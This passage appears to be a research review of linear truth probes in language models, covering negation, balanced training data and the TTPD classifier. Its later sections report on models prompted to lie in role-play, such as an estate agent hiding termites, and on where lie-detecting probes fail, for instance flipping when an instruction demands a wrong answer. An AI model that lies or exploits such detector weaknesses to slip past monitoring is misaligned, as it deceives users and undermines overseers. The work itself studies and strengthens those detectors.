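Bao and colleagues argue that the model matters more than the probe. For each of six topics, they trained four kinds of probe (logistic regression, mass-mean, a support vector machine and a small neural network) on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5.

| Model | Layer probed | Topics with successful transfer |
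|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 12 and 13 of 32 | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 13 of 40 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 12 and 13 of 32 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 33 of 80 | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 33 of 80 | 6 of 6 |

Mistral-7B did about as well as Llama-3.1-8B. From the chat version of Llama-2-13B onwards, the four kinds of probe gave nearly the same results. Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently across negation, and that failures come from the model, not the probing method.

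An AUROC above 0.5 is a lenient criterion for success, because a useful probe needs a much higher score. The smallest dataset, on animals, has 164 statements, and a guessing probe could easily score between 0.41 and 0.59 on it. If the six topics were independent, a guessing probe would score above 0.5 on three of them on average and on four or more about a third of the time. Four successes out of six are therefore weak evidence of transfer.

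Llama-2-7B's score of zero is more informative, because a guessing probe would fail on all six topics only about once in 64 attempts. The probes for this model therefore probably reversed the order of true and false negations on at least some topics. The six successes for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct are equally unlikely to come from guessing, so the difference between the weakest and the strongest model seems real.

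Bao and colleagues probed one layer of each model, so the differences between models may partly reflect the choice of layer. In Llama-3.1-8B they used layers 12 and 13, almost exactly where Poulis and colleagues found t_P and t_G to be equally important. Near that point, small differences between topics decide whether a probe succeeds, so mixed results are expected. In Llama-2-13B they used layer 13, just after the depth at which Marks and Tegmark saw the two truth directions at right angles. Probes might succeed on more topics a few layers higher in both models. Part of the apparent effect of capability could therefore arise because stronger models have processed "not" further by the layer that Bao and colleagues chose.

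Marks and Tegmark also found that larger models represent truth more consistently. Their probes generalised better in the larger LLaMA-2 models. True and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" in the 13B model, but along a common direction in the 70B model. However, these models all come from one family, and Bao and colleagues' models differ in more than size. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, is nearly the same size as Llama-2-7B but is newer and was trained on far more data.

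Probing a later layer does not always help, either. Levinstein and Herrmann's classifiers scored as low as 37% on negated facts even though they read from the last seventh of LLaMA 30b's layers, and Vicidomini's probe flipped halfway through the layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B.

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports that negating statements had no effect on the AUROC of linear and non-linear probes, though it lowered the score of a method based on the model's own output. This contradicts the other results only if the probes had seen no negated statements in training, since a probe retrained on negated statements should do well on them even if t_P is long.

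### Base models and fine-tuning

The strongest evidence that the failure can persist in the upper layers comes from *Represented but misread* (Jochen Laubrock, November 2026). Laubrock compared the base versions of OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B with versions that had gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example conversations. The prompt asked whether a statement was true or false and ended in "Answer:". The probes read the activation at the prompt's last position, two thirds of the way through the model's layers.

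Laubrock reports results as d′ (d-prime), a measure from the psychology of perception:

d′ = √2 · z(AUROC)

The function z converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A d′ of 0 is chance, and a negative d′ means the ranking is reversed. If the scores of true and false statements are normally distributed with equal spread, d′ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The test set had 748 pairs of statements, which limits d′ to 4.54. The table gives d′ for negated statements about cities, with the equivalent AUROC in brackets.

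| | OLMo 2, base | OLMo 2, fine-tuned | Apertus, base | Apertus, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on negated statements | 4.54 (1.00) | at maximum | 4.54 (1.00) | at maximum |
| Probe trained on affirmative statements | −1.28 (0.18) | +0.69 (0.69) | −1.43 (0.16) | +3.05 (0.98) |
| The model's own answers | +0.80 (0.71) | +3.36 (0.99) | −0.88 (0.27) | +4.54 (1.00) |

The first row shows that a linear probe could detect the truth of the negated statements in both base models. But a probe trained on affirmative statements at the same layer and position still ranked most negated pairs in the wrong order. The direction t_G was present, but t_P outweighed it. This happened well past the depth at which Poulis and colleagues' probes for Llama-3.1-8B had recovered.

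Fine-tuning reversed the sign in both models, though much more fully in Apertus. In OLMo 2 the affirmative probe reached an AUROC of only 0.69, while the model's own answers were nearly perfect. The probe is therefore of little use as a lie detector there, since asking the model works better.

Poulis and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models, which may be why they saw the flip disappear by the middle layers. But instruction tuning can't be the whole explanation. Marks and Tegmark saw the two directions align in a base model, and Bao and colleagues found the same number of successes for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B.

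The position at which the probe reads activations may also matter. Laubrock's probe read them at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer, and the base models answered badly. Both answered "False" to almost everything, and Apertus leaned towards "True" more strongly for false negations than for true ones. The probe's reversal may partly reflect these poor answers. A probe that read activations at the statement's full stop might have given a different result, but for truth judgements Laubrock stored only the activations at the last position. He also didn't test whether the answers to individual statements followed the probe's direction.

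The base versions of Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 7B already ranked the negated statements perfectly in their own answers, and OLMo 3 did slightly worse after fine-tuning. Two Gemma 3 models improved after fine-tuning, but their base versions rarely gave either of the two answers the prompt asked for, so the comparison is unreliable. Laubrock ran the affirmative-to-negated test only on OLMo 2 and Apertus, so it's not known whether the probes of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 would have flipped.

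### Where the repair takes place

To locate the improvement, Laubrock joined the lower layers of one version of a model to the upper layers of the other. When the first 8 layers came from the base model and the rest from the fine-tuned one, the combined model still answered questions about negated statements well. When the first 16 came from the base model, the improvement disappeared, and d′ fell from 3.76 to 0.38 in OLMo 2 and from 4.15 to −0.94 in Apertus. Most of the improvement therefore depends on layers 9 to 16 of 32, where t_G also overtakes t_P in Llama-3.1-8B.

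A second experiment copied activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model at chosen positions. In OLMo 2, copying only the activations over the statement at layer 12 produced 82% of the improvement, so fine-tuning had changed how the model represents a negated statement. In Apertus, copying the activations over the statement produced at most 23%, while copying those over the text that follows it, the closing instruction and "Answer:", produced 96% at layer 10.

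Because of this difference, fine-tuning might correct a probe that reads the statement's last token in OLMo 2 but help much less in Apertus, where most of the change comes after the statement.

Laubrock also searched the fine-tuning data for possible causes. The OLMo 2 data contained 2,685 requests to judge statements true or false, and the Apertus data contained an estimated 2,300, many of them mathematical statements with negations. The models may have learned from these examples to take "not" into account, but they could also have learned it from other tasks that require careful reading, and the search doesn't show which.

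### Late layers that work against "not"

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on 648 pairs of prompts, with and without negation, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". They measured how often each model ranked the right answer above a wrong one. Accuracy was 92% to 97% without negation and 45% to 58% with it. Yet in at least 95% of pairs, adding the negation shifted the model toward the right answer. The models were processing "not", but its effect was often too weak to change the answer.

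Zhou and colleagues then blocked attention in every layer from a chosen one to the top of the model, so that each token could attend only to itself and the first token. Accuracy on negated prompts rose in all six models, from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 54.0% to 68.7% in OLMo 2. The higher figures use the best starting layer for each model, so they are somewhat optimistic, but that layer was always in the upper half. Attention in the late layers had been promoting words that go with the negated term, such as "frog" after "not an amphibian".

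They traced how Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B process negation correctly. Attention first carries "not" to the word it negates. Attention in the middle layers then brings a combined representation, something like "not an amphibian", to the end of the prompt, where it makes words such as "mammal" more likely. This is consistent with t_G growing in the middle layers.

The finding about late layers is harder to apply to truth probes. Completing a sentence is a different task from judging one, and an attention step that promotes "frog" need not weaken t_G. If it did, probes trained on affirmative statements should get worse again on negated statements in late layers. In Poulis and colleagues' four models, transfer from affirmative to negated city statements instead stayed strong up to 90% of the way through the layers.

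## Does training on affirmative and negated statements together fix the probe?

The layer, the prompt and fine-tuning all affect how a probe trained on affirmative statements treats negated ones, but the training set is easier to change. In the two-direction equation, the t_P term has opposite signs for affirmative and negated statements, so training on equal numbers of both should cancel it and leave t_G.

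### What the mix does to the direction

Suppose that a share q of the training statements is affirmative and that half the statements of each polarity are true. By the equation, the average activations are

true statements: q(μ_A + t_G + t_P) + (1 − q)(μ_N + t_G − t_P)
false statements: q(μ_A − t_G − t_P) + (1 − q)(μ_N − t_G + t_P)

A mass-mean probe uses the difference between them. The means μ_A and μ_N cancel, which leaves

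w = 2[t_G + (2q − 1) t_P]

With only affirmative statements (q = 1), this is t_A, up to scale. With equal shares of affirmative and negated statements, 2q − 1 is zero, so the probe uses only t_G.

An unequal mix removes only part of t_P. If t_G and t_P are perpendicular, the gap between the average scores of true and false negated statements is proportional to

|t_G|² − (2q − 1)|t_P|²

The probe ranks negated statements correctly on average when this is positive, which means

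q < ½(1 + |t_G|²/|t_P|²)

If t_P is at most as long as t_G, any mix that includes some negated statements meets this condition. If t_P is 1.5 times as long, the limit is ½(1 + 1/2.25), or about 72% affirmative statements. The table uses the same invented setting as before, with t_G = (1, 0), t_P = (0, 1.5) and a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction.

| Affirmative share of training set | Probe direction | True / false negated | AUROC on negated |
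|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | (1, 0) | +1 / −1 | 1.00 |
| 60% | (1, 0.3) | +0.55 / −0.55 | 0.93 |
| 70% | (1, 0.6) | +0.10 / −0.10 | 0.60 |
| 80% | (1, 0.9) | −0.35 / +0.35 | 0.23 |
| 100% | (1, 1.5) | −1.25 / +1.25 | 0.02 |

At 70% affirmative, the probe still ranks negated statements better than chance, but only barely. Its AUROC on affirmative statements rounds to 1.00 in every row, so a test on affirmative statements alone would not reveal the problem. Below about 28% affirmative, the probe flips on affirmative statements instead.

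The limit depends on the layer. Based on the variance shares that Poulis and colleagues measured in Llama-3.1-8B, it is about 63% for layer 7. At layer 12, where t_P and t_G are equally long, training on even a few negated statements should be enough to turn the probe's collapse into a weak but correct ranking.

It also matters that half the statements of each polarity are true. Suppose the two polarities are equally common, but 60% of the affirmative statements and only 40% of the negated ones are true. Then μ_A and μ_N no longer cancel, and w becomes 2t_G + 0.2(μ_A − μ_N). The second term raises the scores of affirmative statements relative to negated ones, whether or not they are true.

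Training on a mix can also make the probe less accurate on affirmative statements. True and false affirmative statements differ along both t_G and t_P, and a probe that uses only t_G ignores the difference along t_P. This hardly matters in the example, where the standard deviation is 0.5. If it is 1.5 instead, the AUROC on affirmative statements is 0.96 for a probe trained only on them and 0.83 for one trained on an equal mix.

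Other ways of fitting a probe work with a less even mix. Among true statements, affirmative and negated ones lie in opposite directions along t_P, which creates a lot of scatter along it. The covariance correction that Marks and Tegmark proposed gives less weight to such directions. In the example, it raises the limit from 72% to about 97%, provided that affirmative and negated statements are centred separately. The least-squares fit that Bürger and colleagues used has no such limit. It estimates t_G and t_P as separate vectors, so if the equation holds, any mix containing both polarities gives the right t_G, and an uneven mix only makes the estimate noisier.

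### Cities with and without their negations

Marks and Tegmark trained probes on the cities dataset alone and on cities plus its negated version, neg_cities, then measured average accuracy on their other datasets. Adding the negated statements improved the average. Most of the gain came from neg_sp_en_trans, the only other dataset they had made by inserting "not", which contains sentences such as "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'".

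The mixed set has twice as many statements, which alone might have improved the probes. But neg_cities contains the same facts as cities, and extra data should also have helped on affirmative test sets. If mixing mainly removes t_P, the formula predicts a gain concentrated on negated sentences.

Adding "smaller than" number comparisons to a training set of "larger than" comparisons also improved accuracy on the other datasets, although neither kind contains "not" or resembles the test sentences. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained on both kinds were more than 95% accurate on Spanish vocabulary, whichever training method Marks and Tegmark used. Pairing statements with their opposites therefore seems to help even when the opposite isn't a grammatical negation.

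In LLaMA-2-70B, mass-mean probes trained on cities plus neg_cities performed poorly, even though the mix was balanced and should have cancelled t_P. Probes trained on both kinds of comparison did well. Marks and Tegmark left this difference as an open question. Adding the cities plus neg_cities direction to the activations strongly affected the model's answers, in an experiment that a later section covers, so the direction probably contained some information about truth. The probes may have performed poorly because the direction also contained features that track truth only in sentences about cities, which adding neg_cities to the training data would not remove.

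Bürger and colleagues ran a similar comparison in LLaMA3-8B. A single direction fitted to affirmative statements about cities worked on affirmative scientific facts but not on negated statements. When they added negated statements to the training set, the resulting direction worked on negated statements too.

### A separate cut-off for each polarity

Removing t_P corrects the ranking but doesn't prevent a threshold shift. Bürger and colleagues designed a classifier to handle this, called TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction). It takes an equal number of affirmative and negated statements, and its training has four steps:

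1. Estimate t_G by least squares, as described earlier.
2. Use logistic regression to find the polarity direction, which points from negated to affirmative statements.
3. Reduce each training activation to two numbers, its positions along t_G and along the polarity direction.
4. Train a logistic regression classifier on those two numbers to predict whether the statement is true.

With d for the polarity direction, the resulting score is

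score(a) = α(t_G · a) + β(d · a) + b

d · a is high for affirmative statements and low for negated ones, so the term β(d · a) moves the cut-off by a different amount for each type.

In the threshold-shift column of the earlier table of failures, the true and false affirmative statements score +2 and −2, and the true and false negated ones score +5 and +3. If d · a is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones, then setting α = 1, β = 2 and b = −2 leaves the affirmative scores unchanged and changes the negated scores to +1 and −1. This puts all four statements on the correct side of zero, which changing b alone could not have done.

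TTPD is still a linear probe, because its score is a weighted sum of the entries of a, but it finds the weights differently from logistic regression. Its last step fits only three numbers (α, β and b), whereas logistic regression on the full activation fits more than 4,000 at once. TTPD does not use t_P, and Bürger and colleagues suggest that a non-linear classifier using both t_G and t_P might be more accurate.

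### Four methods on a topic they had not seen

Bürger and colleagues compared TTPD with three existing methods on LLaMA3-8B. They trained on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements from five topics, tested on both kinds of statement from the sixth, and repeated this for each topic. The table gives the mean accuracy and standard deviation over 20 training runs, each on a different random sample.

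| Method | Accuracy on unseen topics |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 94.6 ± 0.7% |
| TTPD | 93.9 ± 0.2% |
| Mass-mean probe | 92.2 ± 0.4% |
| CCS | 84.8 ± 6.4% |

Logistic regression did slightly better than TTPD, by about its own standard deviation, and the mass-mean probe did slightly worse. Bürger and colleagues fitted a cut-off for the mass-mean probe to make the comparison fair, and with an equal mix of affirmative and negated statements its direction should be nearly the same as t_G. The main difference from TTPD is therefore the polarity direction, which seems to add about 1.7 percentage points here.

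CCS did worst and varied most between runs. It was also trained on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, since each contrast pair was a statement and its negation, but it had no truth labels.

These results suggest that, on familiar kinds of statement, balanced training data matters more than the choice of method. All three supervised methods scored within 2.4 points of each other. In the same model and layer, a classifier trained only on affirmative statements could not separate true negated statements from false ones.

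Bao and colleagues reached a similar view of TTPD, though their evidence is narrower. They trained it on affirmative and negated statements and tested it on yes-or-no questions about a passage, using Llama-3.1-8B. Its output distribution and calibration closely resembled those of the mass-mean probe, and they saw the same in several other tests. They left TTPD out of their main experiments. They also expected it to offer little advantage in capable models, where they believe t_A and t_G lie closer together.

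Balanced training didn't remove every error. Bürger and colleagues found that TTPD still misplaced the cut-off for neg_cities and neg_sp_en_trans, as it did for cities. For example, it labelled "The city of Kalininskiy is not in Russia" true. The polarity direction corrects the average difference between affirmative and negated statements in the training topics, but a new topic can have a different shift.

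In inventors and neg_inventors, the ranking itself was poor. These sets include sentences such as "Gideon Sundback did not live in the U.S.", and the model may not know where less famous inventors lived. Logistic regression also made both kinds of error, but its errors came from the direction more often, and from the cut-off less often, than TTPD's did. Bürger and colleagues think this is because logistic regression learns the direction and the cut-off together, while TTPD learns the direction first.

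Researchers still use t_G with newer models, partly because fitting it doesn't require choosing a regularisation strength, the size of the penalty on large weights. The direction that logistic regression finds depends on this choice. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) fitted t_G to Gemma-2-9b and left logistic regression out of its main analysis.

*Social Priors* (2026) fitted t_G to Qwen3-32B using cities, Spanish vocabulary and the negations of both, with 354 statements in each set. The AUROC was 1.0 within the affirmative statements and within the negated ones. The paper then tested the same direction, without refitting, in 15 models on 200 other statements, where AUROC ranged from 0.94 to 1.00 with a median of 0.96. Despite these high AUROCs, the median probe found only half of the actual positives when the threshold allowed 1% false positives.

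### Why mixed training helped so little in 2023

Levinstein and Herrmann also trained on both polarities, and their classifiers still scored only 53% to 63% on negated statements. Their experiment differed from the later one in many ways:

| | Levinstein and Herrmann | Bürger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Negated share of training set | about 3% when testing on facts | 50% |
| Number of negated training statements | 550 when testing on facts | at most 930 |
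| Topics with negated statements | 1 | 5 |
| Probe | neural network | linear |
| Layer | 52, 56 and 60 of 60 | 12 of 32 |
| Model | LLaMA 30b | LLaMA3-8B, instruction-tuned |

The figure of 930 comes from balancing the datasets. Bürger and colleagues took the same number of statements from each one, so the smallest limited the rest. When they held out animals, the smallest remaining topic was chemical symbols, with 186 statements, and five times 186 is 930. For the other held-out topics, the limit was 820. The two experiments therefore used fairly similar numbers of negated statements but very different numbers of affirmative ones.

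The poor result is unlikely to come from having only one negated topic. Marks and Tegmark and Bürger and colleagues both found that negated sentences about cities were enough to improve results on other negated topics when the mix of affirmative and negated statements was even. The company statements may have been harder to learn from because they don't all follow one template, but neither study tested that.

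The evidence on whether the type of probe matters is indirect. In the more capable models that Bao and colleagues tested, a neural network probe did about as well as linear probes, but all of the probes were trained only on affirmative statements. The comparison doesn't show how a neural network probe would behave if 3% of its training statements were negated. It might memorise those statements as exceptions, especially because it has so many adjustable weights.

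The evidence about layers has the same gap, since Poulis and colleagues also used probes that were not trained on both affirmative and negated statements. Their results suggest that the late layers Levinstein and Herrmann used should have made negation easier. But LLaMA 30b is a base model, like the two whose probes, trained on affirmative statements, still reversed true and false on negated statements in the upper layers, so using late layers may have helped it less.

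That leaves the balance of the training set as the most likely cause. With 97% affirmative statements, 2q − 1 is about 0.93, so a mass-mean probe would keep 93% of t_P. Levinstein and Herrmann's network did better than this suggests, since adding the negated statements raised its accuracy on negated facts. A network trained to reduce its errors can adjust to a small group of statements it keeps getting wrong, whereas adding a small group barely changes an average.

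Balance between affirmative and negated statements could explain these results, but no experiment has isolated its effect. The later studies compared training sets with no negated statements to evenly mixed ones and didn't test the proportions in between. A direct test would repeat Levinstein and Herrmann's experiment with the same model, layers and network, but weight each negated statement about 29 times as heavily in training, so that affirmative and negated statements count equally in total.

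### Balancing topics as well as polarities

Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels t_P, but not every feature that might correlate with truth in the training set. It leaves the features f_i, each tracking truth only within topic i, that Bürger and colleagues found outside the plane of t_G and t_P. The direction they found for cities outside this plane failed on other topics, even when they trained it on both affirmative and negated statements.

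To see why mixing polarities doesn't help, add this feature to the equation:

a ≈ μ_i + τ t_G + τp t_P + τ f_i

The sign of f_i follows τ, just as the sign of t_G does, so it is the same for affirmative and negated statements. With an equal mix of polarities, a mass-mean probe learns

w = 2[t_G + s_1 f_1 + s_2 f_2 + …]

where s_i is topic i's share of the training set. If cities is the only topic, its share is 1 and the probe contains all of f_cities. On statements about animals, that part of the probe adds noise or, if it happens to overlap with something else, a systematic error.

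Training on more topics dilutes these features, but only if no topic dominates. The six affirmative datasets contain 3,167 statements, 1,496 of them from cities. Pooling all the statements would give f_cities a weight of 0.47, compared with 0.17 if the six topics counted equally. If the features are perpendicular and equally long, what remains of them in the probe is 0.54 times as long as a single feature with pooled data and 0.41 times as long with balanced data. Balancing shortens this remainder by about a quarter, and adding topics shortens it further.

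*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar structure in a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers trained probes on statements about five kinds of truth together (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics), then removed the resulting general directions from the activations. New probes, each trained on one kind of statement using what was left, still did well on that kind, but their accuracy on the others fell towards chance.

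Such features don't always stop a probe from transferring. Before any directions were removed, a probe trained on any one of the five kinds worked well on the other four. A probe can contain a topic-specific part and still rank new statements correctly if its general part is strong enough.

Balancing affirmative and negated statements was not enough in a harder test by Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), reported in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*. They built three datasets with nearly equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, covering the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. The true and false statements about cities, for example, include 2,750 affirmative and 2,750 negated statements. After testing 16 open models, they concluded that common probing methods do not give a reliable direction that transfers.

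Their standard was stricter than the one in the comparison of four methods. Each dataset also contains statements about invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which are neither true nor false as far as the model can know. A probe with only two possible answers has to label such a statement true or false, even if its training set balances polarities and topics well.

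## Does the fix carry over to statements unlike the training data?

A probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements works on new topics, but most of the test statements so far resembled the training data. They were short sentences, either affirmative or negated with "not". Other tests changed the form of the sentence, the language, or the situation in which the model produced the statement.

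### Opposites without "not"

Truth probes can fail in the same way on sentences that contain no negation. Marks and Tegmark built two datasets, larger_than and smaller_than, from the numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine, leaving out multiples of ten. Each dataset compares each of the 45 remaining numbers with every other, which gives 45 × 44 = 1,980 statements. Because no number is compared with itself, a smaller_than statement such as "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-seven" is true exactly when the matching larger_than statement is false, so smaller_than is logically equivalent to a negated larger_than.

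Let g be +1 if the first number is larger and −1 if it is smaller. In larger_than, g always equals the truth value τ, and in smaller_than it always equals −τ. A probe trained only on larger_than could therefore detect g instead of τ and mislabel every statement in smaller_than.

If g varies more than truth, true and false statements separate in opposite directions in the two sets, as they did in LLaMA-2-13B but not in the 70B model. In LLaMA-2-7B, Marks and Tegmark saw the statements cluster by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". The 13B plots come from layer 15, three layers above the layer where cities and neg_cities separated at right angles, so the 13B model may resolve "not" earlier than "smaller than".

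Training on both sets should cancel g, just as mixing polarities cancels t_P. This would help explain why probes trained on both kinds of comparison did well on Spanish vocabulary.

Bürger and colleagues ran the test in the other direction, training on affirmative and negated statements from all six of their topics and testing on the number comparisons. TTPD, their classifier that combines t_G with a cut-off that depends on polarity, was 98 ± 1% accurate on larger_than and 99 ± 1% on smaller_than. Logistic regression averaged 90 ± 15% and 92 ± 11%. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a standard deviation of 15 points means that some of the 30 training runs scored far below 90%.

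In LLaMA3-8B, the comparisons separated along t_G but not along t_P. This is consistent with the result from LLaMA-2-13B if LLaMA3-8B represents g only weakly at layer 12, or if it represents g along another direction, which a t_P estimated from sentences with "not" would miss. Fitting a second polarity-sensitive direction to the comparisons alone would help decide between these explanations. If the second is right, each kind of opposite has its own polarity-sensitive direction, and a training set needs both members of every pair of opposites it includes.

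### "And", "or" and German

Bürger and colleagues built further test sets from their six affirmative topics. The conjunctions follow the template "It is the case both that [statement 1] and that [statement 2]." Most of the disjunctions offer two answers for one subject. For example, one says that Malacca is in either Malaysia or Vietnam, which is true because it is in Malaysia. Each of these sets has 500 statements. For German, they machine-translated the first 50 statements of each topic and their negations, 600 in all, and Bürger, a native speaker, checked the translations.

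The classifiers were trained only on English affirmative and negated statements. TTPD did better than logistic regression and CCS on conjunctions and disjunctions, but it did about as well as logistic regression on two large collections of varied English statements, which are similar in form to the training data. On German statements, TTPD's accuracy was only a few percentage points lower than on their English counterparts.

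A probe can score well on these conjunctions and disjunctions by judging only part of each sentence. In a conjunction, each statement is true with probability 1/√2, or about 71%, so that half the conjunctions are true. The second statement is still true in 41% of the false conjunctions, so a probe that judged only that statement would be right about 79% of the time. In the disjunctions about cities, the correct country comes last in half of the true sentences, so a probe that judged only the last country would be right about 75% of the time. Only accuracy well above these figures shows that a probe detects the truth of the whole sentence.

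Adding negated statements to the training data also helped with conjunctions and disjunctions, even though these were built from affirmative statements. Based on the two-direction equation, this may be because training on negated statements removes t_P from the probe. t_P may partly reflect how closely two names are associated. That association is a poor guide to whether a conjunction is true, because 83% of false conjunctions contain one true statement. Adding conjunctions and disjunctions to the training set as well brought only a marginal further gain.

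Bürger and colleagues found some signs of structure outside the plane of t_G and t_P. A direction they found there for statements about cities failed on other topics, but when they added conjunctions to its training data, it worked on conjunctions and disjunctions from other topics. This structure accounts for little of the variance, since a principal component analysis that included conjunctions, disjunctions and German statements still had only two large components.

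When a probe does worse on unfamiliar text, its direction may no longer fit, or the model may no longer separate true statements from false ones. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* isolates the second possibility by training and testing new probes on statements altered in several ways, including typos, negation, and translation into French and Spanish. In Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC was at least 0.96 on Azaria and Mitchell's original statements and fell as the altered text became less probable under the model. Some of TTPD's drop in performance on German may therefore come from the model.

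The negated English sets from Marks and Tegmark, Bürger and colleagues, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad all use "not", so they don't test "never", prefixes such as "un-", or double negation. The German sentences vary the negation slightly more, with examples such as "Feuer braucht keinen Sauerstoff zum Brennen" ("Fire needs no oxygen to burn").

Double negation would be a useful test of what p stands for in the equation. "It is not the case that Paris is not in France" is true. If p depends on whether the number of negations is odd or even, it is +1 here, and the sentence belongs with "Paris is in France". If p depends only on whether a "not" is present, it is −1, and the sentence belongs with true negations such as "Paris is not in Japan". Sentences with one "not" or none can't show which account is right, because both assign the same p to each of them. The two accounts differ only along t_P,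 so if the model represents the double negation as true, a probe that uses t_G alone would call it true on either account. A probe trained on affirmative statements could call it false if p is −1.

### Lies in role-play

Bürger and colleagues also tested whether the classifiers could detect lies that the model itself wrote. They used 26 role-play scenarios, each in one version that gives the model a reason to lie and one that doesn't. In one scenario, the model plays an estate agent and a buyer asks about insects. In the version with a reason to lie, the house has hidden termites and the agent needs the sale. LLaMA3-8B-Instruct wrote four replies to each of the 52 prompts. Bürger sorted the 208 replies by hand and found 55 clearly truthful replies and 49 clear lies. The table compares accuracy on those 104 replies with accuracy on unseen topics.

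| Method | Unseen topics | Role-play replies |
|---|---|---|
| TTPD | 93.9 ± 0.2% | 93.8 ± 1.5% |
| Mass-mean probe | 92.2 ± 0.4% | 90.5 ± 1.5% |
| Logistic regression | 94.6 ± 0.7% | 79 ± 8% |
| CCS | 84.8 ± 6.4% | 73 ± 12% |

Logistic regression matched TTPD on new topics but fell 15 points behind it here. Truthful replies and lies separated almost perfectly along t_G, with an AUROC of about 1.00, compared with 0.86 along the direction logistic regression found. TTPD recognised 91% of the clear lies, while logistic regression recognised only 57%, a figure that varied by 26 points between training runs.

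Both methods had trained on the same even mix of polarities, so the mix doesn't explain the gap. Most of TTPD's lead seems to come from estimating t_G separately instead of fitting thousands of weights together with the cut-off. The mass-mean probe, whose direction is close to t_G when the mix is even, did nearly as well as TTPD. The remaining 3.3 points probably come from the polarity direction, which the mass-mean probe lacks. On unseen topics, TTPD led the mass-mean probe by 1.7 points. The 3.3 points amount to about three of the 104 replies, so there is only slight evidence that correcting the cut-off helps further. The correction was also incomplete. TTPD mislabelled about eight replies, nearly all of them lies, which suggests that the cut-off was misplaced.

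The replies mix affirmative and negated sentences. The truthful estate agent says "there aren't any bug or pest issues", and the lying one says "I don't know of any bug issues". A lying salesman calls a faulty washing machine "completely reliable". Bürger and colleagues broke the results down by how clear each lie was, not by polarity, so we can't tell how many of logistic regression's errors came from negation.

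### Personas and instructions

In those scenarios, the model mostly lied when the prompt gave it an incentive to, so a probe could do well by detecting the incentive instead of the lie. Bürger and colleagues checked the replies that were honest despite such an incentive. There were only six, and TTPD labelled 82% of them truthful on average.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), which Bürger co-wrote, describes a much larger test. Three models played 15 characters who deny basic facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a citizen of the Star Trek universe. Each model answered 1,486 questions once as a helpful assistant and once in character, for a total of 8,916 answers. A good probe should score the factually correct answer higher. In a harder version, both answers came after the character's prompt, so the prompt no longer revealed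 which answer was true.

TTPD was not among the probes they tested, but two of those probes were trained with logistic regression on similar data, affirmative and negated statements about cities and Spanish vocabulary. The first reads the last token of a bare statement. The second puts the statement in the assistant's reply to a request for a fact and reads the marker that ends the reply.

Von Klinski and colleagues also trained another probe on the second probe's data plus a third kind of example. In these examples, an instruction calls for a wrong answer, as when "always answer with No" comes before "Does Oxygen have the symbol O?". The training data include both "Yes" and "No" replies, each labeled by whether it is factually correct.

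The last column of the table shows a test in which the correct answer always breaks an instruction. For example, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe compares "(13)" with "[11]". All figures are AUROCs.

| Model | Training data | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the character's prompt | Correct answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Bare statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
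| | Statements as replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| | Replies plus demanded wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Bare statements | 0.840 | 0.823 | 0.050 |
| | Statements as replies | 0.735 | 0.668 | 0.035 |
| | Replies plus demanded wrong answers | 0.945 | 0.900 | 0.988 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Bare statements | 0.625 | 0.626 | 0.514 |
| | Statements as replies | 0.672 | 0.215 | 0.044 |
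| | Replies plus demanded wrong answers | 0.964 | 0.988 | 1.000 |

The two older designs had trained on both polarities, but in five of six cases they still ranked wrong answers that followed the instructions above right answers that broke them. This flip has a different cause. Let k be +1 when the instructions call for the true answer and −1 when they call for a false one, so that an answer complies when τk is +1. If the model has a direction t_C for compliance, and k is +1 throughout training, the probe learns t_G + t_C. When k is −1, true and false answers separate along t_G − t_C, so the probe flips if t_C is longer than t_G. Adding negated statements to the training data removes t_P from the probe but not t_C.

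The account fits the second probe best, because its training prompts are requests for a fact and a true statement complies with them. The bare-statement probe was trained without instructions, yet it flipped in two of the three models, so compliance with a request can't fully explain the flips.

Adding examples in which wrong answers were demanded supplied the missing k = −1 cases and repaired the probe in all three models. Its perfect scores on the instruction test are less surprising, since von Klinski and colleagues designed the training data to remove that confound. The persona results are stronger evidence because the training data contained no characters. On Llama, a probe trained without the added chemical symbols topic scored about the same, so the gain seems to come from the new kind of example. The probe still had weak spots, such as an AUROC of 0.693 on Gemma 3 for a wizard from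 the Harry Potter universe when both answers followed the character's prompt.

Some of the poor results for bare statements come from the token the probe reads. On Llama, moving the bare-statement probe to the marker that ends the reply raised its AUROC from 0.628 to 0.900 when each answer followed its own prompt.

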